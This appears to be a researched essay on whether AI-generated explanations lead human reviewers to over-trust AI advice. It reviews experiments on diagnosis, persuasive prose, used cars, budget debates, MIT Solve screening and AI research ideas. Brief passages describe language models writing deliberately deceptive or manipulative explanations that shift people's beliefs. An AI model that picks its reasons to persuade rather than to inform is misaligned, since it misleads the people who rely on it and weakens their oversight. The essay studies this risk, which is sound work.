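By this measure, students who saw reasons treated the AI as 88.2% accurate in the cases where it was right, which is 15.2 points too high. But students who saw only the recommendation already overrated it by 10.9 points in those cases, so reasons added 4.3 points. A figure above 73% also may not be a mistake in those cases, since an ideal judge would trust the AI completely when it was right and not at all when it was wrong. A better test is how much more the students trusted the AI when it was right than when it was wrong. That gap was 8.1 points without reasons (83.9% against 75.8%) and 9.0 points with them (88.2% against 79.2%), so reasons made the students trust the AI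 more but left them about as poor at judging when to trust it.

Some students saw probabilities for several diagnoses instead of a single recommendation. When the AI was wrong and gave no reasons, these students kept 18.2% of their points on the true diagnosis, compared with 10.4% for those who saw a single recommendation. With reasons, the figures were 11.6% and 7.3%. The advantage of showing uncertainty shrank from 7.8 percentage points to 4.3, though a change of that size could easily be due to chance. If it is real, a confident argument can partly cancel the benefit of showing uncertainty.

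Khanna and colleagues contrast their results with a 2024 study by Graeber, Roth and Schesch, in which people explained their answers to financial questions to each other. There, explanations helped true answers spread more than false ones, largely because the people who were right gave richer explanations. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a language model explains a wrong diagnosis just as richly as a right one. A board would therefore learn much less from the length of an AI system's case for a plan than from the length of a ward manager's, since a manager with a bad plan might struggle to fill three pages.

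### Whether expertise protects

Some doctors seem to handle advice that comes with an explanation better than the students did. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how people diagnose skin conditions with explanations from a language model. Lay users became more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, while experienced primary-care doctors benefited either way. When the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they saw its suggestion first. Orson Xu, who led the study, says in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that AI often misleads the people it could help most.

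The University of Michigan describes an earlier study in which explanations did not reliably help clinicians recognise bad AI advice. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, points out that clinicians have to understand an explanation before they can use it to find a fault. When the AI was wrong, reasons lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points (from 25.5% to 15.5%) among the quarter of Khanna and colleagues' students with the most accurate first diagnoses, and by 2.6 points among the least accurate quarter, who had less to lose. When the AI was right, reasons raised the most accurate quarter's accuracy by only 4.2 points, so their overall improvement was very small.

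In a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading explanations lowered accuracy. Correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation, though a trial of this size could easily miss a gain of a few points. Neither this trial nor the larger Chinese experiment supports the hope that novices will recognise a bad explanation when they can read it.

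### More persuasive prose

If reasons mislead because they are persuasive, more persuasive reasons should mislead more. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people. Each person judged 20 cases from short tables of facts and found out after each one whether they had been right. Half judged whether a person earned more than a certain amount, and half judged whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction, while the others also read an explanation by GPT-4o in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations were similar in length across styles.

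Marusich and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups, though they had expected accuracy to fall as the explanations became more persuasive. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. The increase was less certain with persuasive explanations, and it tapered off with extremely persuasive ones, which contained exaggerated and manipulative language. People took longest to answer after reading the extremely persuasive explanations.

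In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase came from cases in which the AI was wrong. This is weak evidence that explanations made people worse at telling when the AI was wrong. If people had followed the AI 5 points more often in every case, their accuracy would have risen by about 2 points. With 80 people per group and 20 cases each, the difference in accuracy between two groups has a standard error of about 1.6 points from chance alone. The experiment therefore could not reliably distinguish worse judgment from greater leniency.

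The result for neutral prose is more useful to a hospital board. Plain explanations increased reliance most clearly, and a board member who has learned to distrust salesmanship would find nothing suspicious in three sober, well-organised pages of this kind.

All the explanations in this experiment supported the answer that GPT-4o had given. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied explanations meant to deceive. They reported that language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often with deceptive explanations than with honest ones. Marusich and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that deceptive explanations can persuade more than accurate ones or none. This fits Nguyen's argument that an account is easier to make clear when it does not have to be accurate. Beliefs about misinformation are quite different from plans for hospital beds, and a system that picks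 its reasons for their effect is different from one that makes an honest mistake, though a board usually cannot tell which kind of system wrote its three pages.

### Used cars

The results most favourable to explanations come from an experiment on used-car prices. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria who had bought or evaluated used cars but did not do so for a living. Each participant saw 16 listings with photographs, technical details and an asking price, and judged whether the price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had supplied the correct answers. Participants also saw the answer given by GPT-5.1, another OpenAI model, and the researchers chose the listings so that the model was right exactly 75% of the time.

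Half the participants also read the model's reasons. Separately, half saw how the model judged the price from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone, as well as its overall verdict. The table shows how often people followed the model in each condition. The values of d' and c are calculated from these rates, and a lower c means people followed the model more readily.

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d' | c |
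|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 69.9% | 60.0% | 0.27 | −0.39 |
| Reasons | 74.6% | 62.3% | 0.35 | −0.49 |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 58.1% | 0.31 | −0.36 |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 74.7% | 64.2% | 0.30 | −0.51 |

When the AI gave reasons, people followed its correct advice more often, but they overrode about the same share of its wrong advice (37.7%, compared with 40.0% without reasons). They made about 65% of decisions correctly with reasons and 62% without, which on its face looks like better judgment.

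Mishra and colleagues warn against reading it that way. The effect of reasons on following the advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong verdicts, so people may have followed the model a little more often in general. The advice was wrong in only a quarter of the trials, so a small increase in following wrong advice would be hard to detect. The rise in d' from 0.27 to 0.35 is smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.10 even if every judgment was independent. The results are compatible with either a modest improvement in discrimination or none. Discrimination was poor in both cases, and people would have scored 75% by accepting every verdict.

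Showing people the model's separate verdicts from the photographs and the technical details made them accept its advice more often, with no sign that they got better at telling right advice from wrong. When the two verdicts agreed, people who saw them followed right advice more often (80.0% rather than 70.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (25.0% rather than 37.5%). When the verdicts disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. The researchers had arranged for the model to be right 75% of the time in both cases, so agreement was not a sign of accuracy.

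Many rationales rely on agreement of this kind. An AI system could support the bed plan with a queueing simulation, a summary of published research and a cost estimate that all reach the same conclusion. A single mistaken assumption could affect all three analyses, because one system would have produced them, just as one model produced both verdicts on each car. Goldman's point about followers of a guru therefore applies here, although the board might count the analyses as three sources of support because each looks like separate work.

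### Conversations and bare hints

Reviewers can question an AI system as well as read its writing, and *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied advice given in conversation. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to defend. Each question had two options, but people in a preliminary study got only 47% right, which means the wrong answer was more appealing on many of the questions.

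In one of the four experiments, conversations were much more persuasive than hints that only stated which answer was correct. Some of the difference may come from things other than reasons, since flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. Across the experiments, the model was more persuasive when defending a true answer than a false one, but only with participants who were initially very confident. Bare hints showed no such advantage for true answers. Perhaps people notice an argument's faults mainly when they already have a firm view to test it against, which a hospital board judging an unfamiliar plan usually lacks.

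Jones and colleagues also varied the model's track record. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right later persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. When they did not learn the answers, the consistently right model persuaded them 38% of the time and the consistently wrong one 48%, which was not a reliable difference. The accountant's plan to judge the system by its record therefore depends on somebody having checked what happened on the wards, because experience with the system alone would not help her much.

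### An argument against a budget

None of these participants had to approve a plan. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) came closer, asking 407 people in the United Kingdom to read about an invented city threatened by floods. The city was considering automatic flood barriers, and experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then questioned an AI assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and made both judgments again.

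The assistant used the same counterarguments with everyone but presented them in four ways. The plain version had a neutral tone. The tailored version used analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies to explain the points. The warm version added greetings, praise and emojis, and the last version was both warm and tailored.

| Version of the assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Initial approvers who switched to rejection |
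|---|---|---|
| Plain | 11.5 points | 41 of 68 (60%) |
| Tailored | 4.4 points | 39 of 72 (54%) |
| Warm | 4.0 points | 42 of 73 (58%) |
| Warm and tailored | 8.2 points | 44 of 78 (56%) |

The plain version lowered confidence the most. The difference was statistically significant against the tailored version and the warm version, but not against the version that combined them. Yazan and colleagues suggest that emojis may have made the warm assistant seem less competent and that analogies may have weakened the tailored assistant's arguments, but they tested neither explanation. Decisions did not differ significantly between versions. Overall, approval of the budget fell from 71% to 33%.

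That is a very large change for a conversation in a survey that took most people about 12 minutes. It suggests that an AI system can change reviewers' verdicts on a public plan without having any information about them or flattering them. Decisions also seem to have changed much more than confidence, which fell by only 7 points on average. Many participants may have been nearly undecided between approving and rejecting, or they may have still trusted the experts' evaluation but decided that the money would do more good elsewhere.

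How much the reasons contributed is less clear. Every participant received arguments, so nobody knows how many would have switched if the assistant had only said the budget was too high. The experiment also had no group that decided twice without talking to the assistant. That matters because, in Meyers and colleagues' work on the illusion of explanatory depth, people lowered their ratings somewhat even after an irrelevant task. The assistant also ended its answers by encouraging participants to reconsider the budget, which some may have taken as a request to change their minds.

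Yazan and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to experts. Their design only weakly supports this, because the assistant spoke last and the experts could not reply. If the experts had replied, some participants might have switched back. The scenario also has no correct answer, so participants who switched may have wrongly rejected a prudent budget or sensibly rejected a wasteful one. Finally, the assistant argued against a plan, so the experiment does not show whether similar arguments would win approval for a plan that people had at first rejected.

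### From advice to designs

The participants in these experiments were in much the same position as the hospital board. Most knew something about the subject but not enough to be sure, and they read or heard a language model's argument for a conclusion.

One difference is that a medical student told only "Diagnosis B" has nothing to examine except the case, so even one sentence of reasons adds a lot. The bed plan is informative without a rationale, because the accountant can ask whether 30 beds are enough, or whether one coordinator can cover four wards at night. Reasons might therefore add less to a design than to a diagnosis. But a three-page rationale leaves more room for persuasion than one sentence, so these experiments do not show whether the effect on a board would be smaller or larger.

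A medical student also chooses from a list that contains the right answer, whereas the board's best option may be a plan that nobody has drafted. The student made her own diagnosis before the AI gave its advice, so Khanna and colleagues could see when students abandoned right answers. A board that has never tried to allocate the beds itself has no earlier answer to compare with the AI's plan, so if it adopts a bad one, it may never notice that the AI's reasons changed its mind.

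Another important difference is how often the advice is right. The AI was right in about 70% to 75% of cases in the experiments on diagnoses, predictions and used cars, so trusting it more in general usually helped. Nobody knows how often it is right about hospital bed plans, and the share may be lower for an unfamiliar kind of design than for standard medical cases. The hospital could estimate it only by carrying out a fair sample of the system's plans, including some that the board found unconvincing.

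## The field experiment on screening health innovations

One large experiment gave people AI recommendations, with reasons, as they judged real designs. MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that supports social ventures, runs yearly competitions that attract more entries than its staff can easily read. Its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge drew 531 proposals for using technology to improve access to health care. For *The Narrative AI Advantage*, an August 2024 working paper, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues selected 48 of these at random and asked 228 people which should go forward. The screeners made some decisions without AI advice, some with a recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4, and some with both the recommendation and the model's reasons for it.

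The experiment therefore has the recommendation-only condition that the flood-budget study lacked, and its participants judged designs rather than diagnoses or car prices. But GPT-4 only advised on designs that people had proposed, and it usually advised rejecting them.

### How the screening worked

MIT Solve's screeners ask five questions about each proposal, in this order:

1. Is the application complete, appropriate and intelligible?
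2. Has the venture at least reached the prototype stage?
3. Does it address the challenge?
4. Does it depend on technology?
5. Is it good enough that an outside reviewer should take the time to read and score it?

A proposal that fails on any question goes no further. The questions about the prototype, the challenge and the technology have factual answers, so staff consider them objective. Staff consider it a matter of opinion whether an application is intelligible and whether it deserves a reviewer's time.

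Lane and colleagues put each question to GPT-4 separately, along with one proposal from the previous year that had passed on that question and one that had failed. GPT-4 wrote about 200 words of reasoning and then gave a percentage for how likely the proposal was to meet the criterion. It recommended passing only the 20 of 48 proposals that reached 75% on all five questions. Going by the proportions in the paper, it rejected 11 of the others on objective grounds and 17 on subjective ones.

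The AI's strictness was largely the researchers' choice. They told GPT-4 to pass only entries that clearly met the criterion. They chose the 75% threshold because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the entries. Lane and colleagues call the threshold somewhat arbitrary, since GPT-4's percentages are not true probabilities. A lower threshold would have turned some of GPT-4's rejections into approvals.

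Of the 228 screeners, 72 were MIT Solve staff, reviewers and other affiliates. The paper calls them experts because they knew MIT Solve, though they did not necessarily know medicine. The other 156 were community screeners, of whom 113 were business undergraduates and 43 came from a leadership programme for low-income students and recent graduates who were the first in their families to attend college.

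Each person worked under two of the three conditions, in random order, and judged between 5 and 15 proposals in each. This produced 3,002 decisions, or about 62 per proposal. Everyone could read the full applications, and a timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each one.

Screeners took about as long when they saw the AI's reasons as when they had no AI advice. The estimated difference was two seconds, with a standard error of four. Reading 200 words of reasons takes most of a minute at an ordinary speed, so anyone who read them in full probably spent less time on the proposal. The hospital board would face the same trade-off if it read a three-page rationale in a meeting of fixed length.

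### What the reasons changed

| | No AI advice | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, all proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreed where it advised rejection | 38% | about 60% | 65% |
| Agreed where it advised passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Share of proposals passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |

(Agreement without AI advice means that the screener happened to reach the same decision as GPT-4.)

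People judging on their own were much more lenient than GPT-4, which passed only 42% of the proposals. Most disagreements were therefore over proposals that GPT-4 rejected, and these were also the proposals where its reasons had an effect.

Adding reasons to GPT-4's recommendation had a reliable effect only when GPT-4 rejected proposals on subjective grounds. Screeners passed 76.3% of these proposals without AI advice, 56.0% when they saw the recommendation and 44.5% when they also saw the reasons. The paper estimates the effect of reasons at 12 percentage points. When GPT-4 rejected proposals on factual grounds, screeners passed 40.7% without advice, 17.8% with the recommendation and 21.1% when they also saw the reasons, and the last two figures do not differ reliably.

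A recommendation without an explanation accounts for about 20 of the 32 points by which explained advice lowered the pass rate on subjective grounds. The bare recommendation also produced most of the effect in Khanna and colleagues' experiment with medical students.

Reasons may matter most when a reviewer has little to check them against, which would explain the contrast between the two kinds of criterion. A screener who reads in GPT-4's advice that a venture may lack a prototype can check its stage of development in the application, but nothing there settles whether the venture is worth a reviewer's time. Without advice, screeners passed the 17 proposals that GPT-4 rejected on subjective grounds almost as often as the 20 it approved (76.3% against 78.0%), so they had apparently not noticed whatever led GPT-4 to reject them. Judging the merit of a bed plan is more like judging whether a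 venture is worth a reviewer's time than checking whether a prototype exists.

The 12-point effect is probably less certain than its p-value of 0.006 suggests. The standard errors are about what one would expect if all the decisions were independent, but each person made about 13 decisions and everybody judged the same few proposals. A different set of 17 proposals might have produced a noticeably larger or smaller effect. The effect did stay at 11 to 13 points when Lane and colleagues adjusted for differences between proposals and between screeners.

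GPT-4's rationales swayed experts no less than community screeners. On the proposals that GPT-4 rejected for subjective reasons, adding its rationales to the recommendation lowered the pass rate by about 14 points among experts and 11 among community screeners. The recommendation alone lowered experts' pass rate by 12 points and community screeners' by 23, so experts seemed to resist it better, though chance could explain that difference.

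### What the mouse clicks show

Lane and colleagues recorded mouse clicks in three of the four participant groups as a rough measure of how closely people examined each proposal. They report that when GPT-4 advised rejection on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override the advice, particularly if they had read GPT-4's reasons. This would be good news, because it would mean that reasons help attentive reviewers catch mistakes.

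Their figures support a weaker claim. Among people without AI advice, those who clicked more rejected more of these proposals, with a slope of −0.39 for each unit of log clicks. Among people who read the AI's reasons, the slope was still slightly negative, at −0.11 (−0.394 + 0.285), so readers who clicked more did not pass more of these proposals than readers who clicked less. The gap between people with explained advice and people without advice narrowed as clicks increased, but this was because unadvised people who clicked a lot were rejecting more proposals on their own.

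For subjective rejections, clicking was most strongly associated with rejecting among screeners who saw only the AI's recommendation. Lane and colleagues suggest that these screeners searched the proposal to find out what the AI had objected to, while those who had its reasons felt less need to. That would fit Nguyen's argument that a sense of clarity ends inquiry. However, the slopes in the two AI conditions (−0.31 and −0.22) differ by less than the standard error of the difference. Screeners also chose how much to click, and they may have clicked more on proposals they already doubted.

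### Whether the decisions got better

MIT Solve's judges separately rated the 48 proposals on four qualities, and each judge scored six chosen at random. If screeners are good at their job, the proposals they pass should have higher ratings than the ones they reject. The table shows the difference in ratings between the two groups. The ratings averaged between 3.5 and 4.

| Rating by the judges | No AI advice | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
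|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the challenge | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Screeners separated strong proposals from weak ones better with AI advice than without it, whether or not the advice included reasons. Adding reasons brought no visible further improvement. Lane and colleagues wrote in 2024 that screeners who saw only the recommendation did better than both other groups, but the differences between the two AI conditions could easily be due to chance.

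This analysis was in an appendix. The main conclusion of the 2024 paper, whose title was a question about whether there was a "narrative AI advantage", was that screeners were more willing to follow explained advice on subjective questions. *The Narrative AI Advantage*, a short conference version by Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues (2024), recommended that people keep oversight of those questions. Neither paper treated reasons mainly as a hazard.

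A year later, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) described an "oversight paradox" in the same 3,002 decisions in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. They concluded that, compared with the recommendation alone, adding reasons made screeners comply more but did not improve their choices. They also saw signs that reasons led screeners to reject unconventional proposals with high potential. Screeners followed the AI more when its reasons were persuasive and its assessments were consistent across the five criteria, and the researchers took this as a sign that people were using coherence as a shortcut. But everyone who saw reasons for a given proposal saw the same ones, so the most convincing reasons may have been those given for the proposals with the clearest faults.

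The version that the press covered in August and September 2026 is more negative. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, it found that recommendations alone improved decisions while recommendations with reasons did not. In the 2025 version, both kinds of advice had beaten unaided screening. The new benchmark may explain the change. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology company's summary of the research, says that the verdicts of four human experts determined which decisions counted as correct. Scoring decisions as right or wrong can give a different answer from comparing average ratings, because a proposal just above the line then counts as much as an outstanding one. (Wright also describes all 228 screeners as experienced evaluators, although most were students or recent graduates.)

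Okoone adds that reasons reduced the number of weak proposals that screeners passed and substantially increased the number of good ones they rejected. In signal detection terms, screeners seem to have become less lenient, with no sign that they got better at discriminating between good and weak proposals. A weak proposal that passes wastes some of an outside reviewer's time and can still be rejected in later rounds, but a good one that fails screening is out of the competition. The second mistake is therefore worse for MIT Solve unless it is very short of reviewers.

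In an interview for ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, gave figures for proposals that GPT-4 had advised rejecting but that experts rated highly. Screeners who saw only the recommendation overrode it about 80% of the time, while those who also saw reasons overrode it about 40% of the time. False rejections of these proposals would therefore have tripled, from about 20% to 60%.

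Those figures probably describe very few proposals. In the 2024 data, reasons reduced overrides by only about 5 points across all 28 proposals that GPT-4 advised rejecting, from 40% to 35%. If reasons reduced overrides of mistaken rejections by 40 points and did not increase overrides of sound ones, then at most about an eighth of the 28 rejections were mistaken, or three or four proposals. Ayoubi may have been working from a later analysis that divides the data differently, but a handful of proposals can show only that persuasive reasons can lead a reviewer to abandon a correct judgment, not how often they do.

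According to Wright, the 2026 version attributes the lost overrides to screeners relying on persuasive text instead of checking for themselves. The equal decision times are consistent with this explanation, since reading the reasons took time that screeners could have spent on the application, but the 2024 click data give it little support. Another possibility is that screeners read the reasons, checked them, and found them convincing on a question where reasonable people differ.

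### When the AI advised passing

The hospital board worries that a rationale will get a bad plan approved. The closest comparison in this experiment is between advice to pass a proposal with and without reasons, and the reasons made no difference. For the 20 proposals that GPT-4 approved, screeners passed 78.0% when they had no advice and 88.4% when they saw its recommendation, whether or not it included reasons. With about 400 decisions in each condition, an effect of more than roughly 5 points in either direction would be hard to reconcile with these results.

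APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*, which summarises a press report on the 2026 version, says that screeners also agreed when the AI approved proposals that the experts considered weak. The 2024 figures suggest that the recommendation alone could have caused this.

When GPT-4 advised passing a proposal and gave reasons, the pass rate rose by about 16 points among community screeners and only 3 among experts, compared with no advice. When it gave the same advice without reasons, the rises were about 14 and 7 points. Although the experiment found in general that expertise made no difference, explained advice to approve influenced the less experienced screeners significantly more. Even among them, advice with reasons raised the pass rate only about 3 points more than the recommendation alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

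The AI's advice to pass also had a larger effect on people who trusted the AI more. Each extra point of trust, on a seven-point scale, was associated with an effect 4 or 5 points larger, whether or not the AI gave reasons. However, Lane and colleagues asked about trust after the screening, and people may have reported more trust because they had followed the advice.

Several things could plausibly explain why reasons had no effect here. Most screeners already liked these proposals, so few remained to be persuaded. Screeners in every condition could also read the applicants' own answers about what made their solution innovative and why their team was well placed to deliver it. Another 200 words in favour from GPT-4 may have told them little new, whereas an objection was new. An argument for rejection also needs only one fault, while an argument for passing has to cover all five criteria. Finally,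 reviewers may respond more strongly to criticism than to praise.

The experiment varied whether a second opinion came with reasons. It did not vary the rationales for the designs, which were the applicants' own answers. The equivalent at the hospital would be to give the board the bed plan and its three pages, then have another AI system recommend adopting or rejecting the plan, with or without an explanation. The results show that explaining such a recommendation can change verdicts on real designs, in this case by making reviewers reject more of them, but they do not show that a design's own rationale raises approval.

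A better test would take proposals that unaided reviewers tend to reject, have an AI system argue for them, and show its argument to half the reviewers. It would also need to track how the ventures turned out, since a well-written application could have misled the judges and the expert panel as easily as the screeners.

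## AI research proposals rated before and after being carried out

Two studies at Stanford University followed up on research ideas that experts had rated, which the MIT Solve experiment did not do for the ventures its screeners judged. In the first study, experts rated ideas written by people and by an AI system. In the second, other researchers spent about 100 hours each carrying out some of those ideas, and experts rated the results without knowing where the ideas came from. Like the hospital's bed plan, a research idea requires somebody to commit months of work before anyone learns whether it was good.

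The two sets of scores can show whether reviewers thought too well of an idea on paper, but not how much its rationale contributed.

### Producing comparable proposals

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Each had ten days to write one idea for a new way of prompting language models, on one of seven topics such as factual accuracy or social bias. They earned $300 each and spent 5.5 hours on average. For each of their ideas, an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, then produced another on the same topic.

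The system first collected up to 120 relevant papers on a topic and wrote 4,000 short ideas. Most were near-duplicates, and a similarity filter left about 200. The system expanded these into full proposals and ranked them in a five-round tournament. In each round, the model compared pairs of proposals with similar scores so far and gave a point to the one it thought better. The researchers had chosen this ranker because, when given one accepted and one rejected conference submission, it picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. The reviewers received the top-ranked proposals and a second set of 49 that Si had picked by hand from the system's output.

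All the proposals, human and AI, followed the same template, based partly on guidelines for grant applications, with sections for a title, problem statement, motivation, method, step-by-step experiment plan, test cases and fallback plan. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and Si checked that the human ones had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI proposals from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing. The AI proposals were still longer, averaging about 1,190 words compared with 900 for the human ones.

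### Scores on paper

Seventy-nine experts wrote 298 blind reviews, spending about half an hour on each. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the AI ideas 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. This difference was significant whether Si and colleagues treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The AI ideas also scored higher for excitement (5.19 against 4.55), but this difference was not significant when each idea was one data point. Expected effectiveness (5.47 against 5.13) and overall score (4.85 against 4.68) did not differ significantly in any of the three analyses. The experts therefore found the AI ideas more novel, but not clearly better. The AI ideas that Si picked by hand did somewhat better, with an overall score of 5.34.

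The comparison was also uneven in the AI's favour. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, points out that the AI system sampled a great many ideas while each person contributed one. Of the 49 human authors, 37 had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their own past ideas.

The experts' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but only weakly with their scores for feasibility (0.10). This may be partly because the instructions called for feasible projects, so the proposals varied less in feasibility. But the pattern also suggests that reviewers were mostly judging how good a project would be if it worked.

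### Scores after the work

In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher chose a topic and received a random idea from it, without learning its source. Over three months, they ran the experiments and each wrote a four-page paper. They could adjust experimental details but not substantially change the method. A group of 58 experts then wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers and code, four or five for each project.

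| | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out | Extra fall for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 1.35 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before they were carried out, but lower on every measure afterwards. Their overall score fell by 1.98 points, compared with 0.63 for the human ideas. The scores before execution come from the first study but cover only the 43 ideas that researchers carried out, so they differ slightly from the averages given earlier.

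When each idea is counted once, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures before they were carried out, and their scores then fell significantly more on all four. Afterward the AI ideas scored lower, but the difference was not significant on any measure. It is significant for excitement, effectiveness and overall score if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate data point, but that analysis overstates the evidence because reviews of the same project are not independent. The studies therefore support the claim that AI ideas lost more than human ideas did, but leave open whether they ended up worse.

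The average project in either group would have fallen short of the standard of a major AI conference. On the form used to rate the finished projects, a 5 meant just below that standard and a 3 meant a clear rejection.

Ideas' scores as proposals were also poor predictors of their scores after being carried out. Among AI ideas, the correlation between the two scores was −0.09 for overall quality, 0.17 for effectiveness and −0.32 for excitement. Among human ideas, the correlations were 0.16, 0.02 and 0.21, respectively. With so few projects, any of these correlations could differ from zero by chance, and a true correlation of about 0.3 for overall quality would also fit the data.

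Some of this weakness comes from disagreement among reviewers. *IdeaScientist* (2026), a paper on another system for generating research ideas, reports a correlation of 0.56 between two experts who scored the same 50 AI proposals. If reviewers at both Stanford stages had agreed that well, the correlation between the average of two early reviews and the average of four late ones could still have reached about 0.77. But Si and colleagues' early reviewers seem to have agreed less. When half of them picked out the best and worst ideas, the other half's scores matched those picks only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same test gives 71.9% for papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, but those papers, unlike the proposals, report results.

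The early reviewers had little ability to tell better ideas from worse ones (discrimination, in signal detection terms), whether the ideas came from humans or AI. On average, the effectiveness they expected of human ideas almost exactly matched what later reviewers found, but they rated AI ideas too highly.

### Other explanations for the fall

Nobody in these studies approved or rejected proposals, so excess approval is an inference from initial scores that were too high, and the scores could have fallen for other reasons.

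Regression to the mean is probably the most serious of them. An idea that looks unusually good on first inspection tends to look less good on the second, because part of the first impression was luck. The ranker's choice of the best-looking proposals from a large pool seems to invite this. But the ranker had finished before any person scored an idea, so its lucky errors could not have inflated the reviewers' scores unless the reviewers made the same errors. There is little sign that they did. In Si and colleagues' test of whether the ranker could tell the reviewers' favourite ideas from their least favourite, it was right 53.3% of the time. (Many of the ideas in that test had already won the ranker's tournament, which would make any agreement harder to see.)

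The choice of ideas to carry out could also have introduced luck. The 24 AI ideas in the second study had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with 5.48 for the 49 picked by the ranker and 5.57 for the 49 picked by Si. The 19 human ideas had averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all 49. If these differences were entirely luck, then measured from the averages of the full sets, AI ideas would have fallen by about 1.4 points and human ideas by about 0.3. The extra fall for AI ideas would be a little over 1 point rather than 1.8. Regression to the mean could thus account for about two-fifths of the effect, and with only 43 projects, the rest is near the limit of what chance could produce.

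A different group of reviewers scored the finished projects, and they judged "effectiveness" by measured results rather than a forecast. Stricter reviewers would have lowered the scores of both human and AI ideas, which may be why the overall score of human ideas dropped while their other scores held. But the same group reviewed both kinds of project without knowing which ideas came from AI, so general strictness cannot explain why AI ideas fell further.

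The comments suggest that reviewers judged the ideas on different grounds once they could see results. Those who saw only the proposal often assumed that the method would work. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Those who saw results asked whether the method beat a simple alternative, what resources it needed, and whether the experiments supported the claims. Ambitious ideas benefit most from an assumption of success, because their ratings would fall furthest if it proved false. This could explain why excitement fell so far for AI ideas and not at all for human ones. Reviewers of the human ideas had more often described them as unlikely to break new ground but likely to work.

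The researchers might also have weakened the AI ideas by changing them or carrying them out poorly. Si and colleagues counted an average of 3.1 changes per AI idea and 2.9 per human idea, all to details such as datasets, models or measures. Reviewers rated the two groups almost equally for faithfulness to the original idea (6.42 and 6.48 out of 10) and identically for code quality. However, the researchers spent less time on the AI ideas (94 hours, compared with 113 for the human ideas). Another 23 researchers started but did not finish, but only one left because of the idea, which was too vague to carry out.

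One kind of change affected only AI ideas. Six of these ideas called for people to judge the results, and the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving out all six did not change the conclusions.

The fall in novelty is harder to attribute to execution, because experiments can show that an idea doesn't work but don't make it less new. Other researchers could have lowered the scores by publishing similar ideas in the meantime, but the novelty score of human ideas stayed the same. The most likely explanation is that the first reviewers overrated how new the AI ideas were, although regression to the mean could again account for part of the fall.

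### What a common style leaves in place

Marusich and colleagues' experiment on persuasive explanations varied the prose while keeping the prediction the same. Si and colleagues instead tried to keep the prose style constant across different ideas. They had a language model rewrite every proposal in the same style, so fluent sentences and a confident tone could no longer favour the AI ideas by much. The appeal of the AI ideas must have come mostly from the problem each proposal described, the method it offered and the results it promised.

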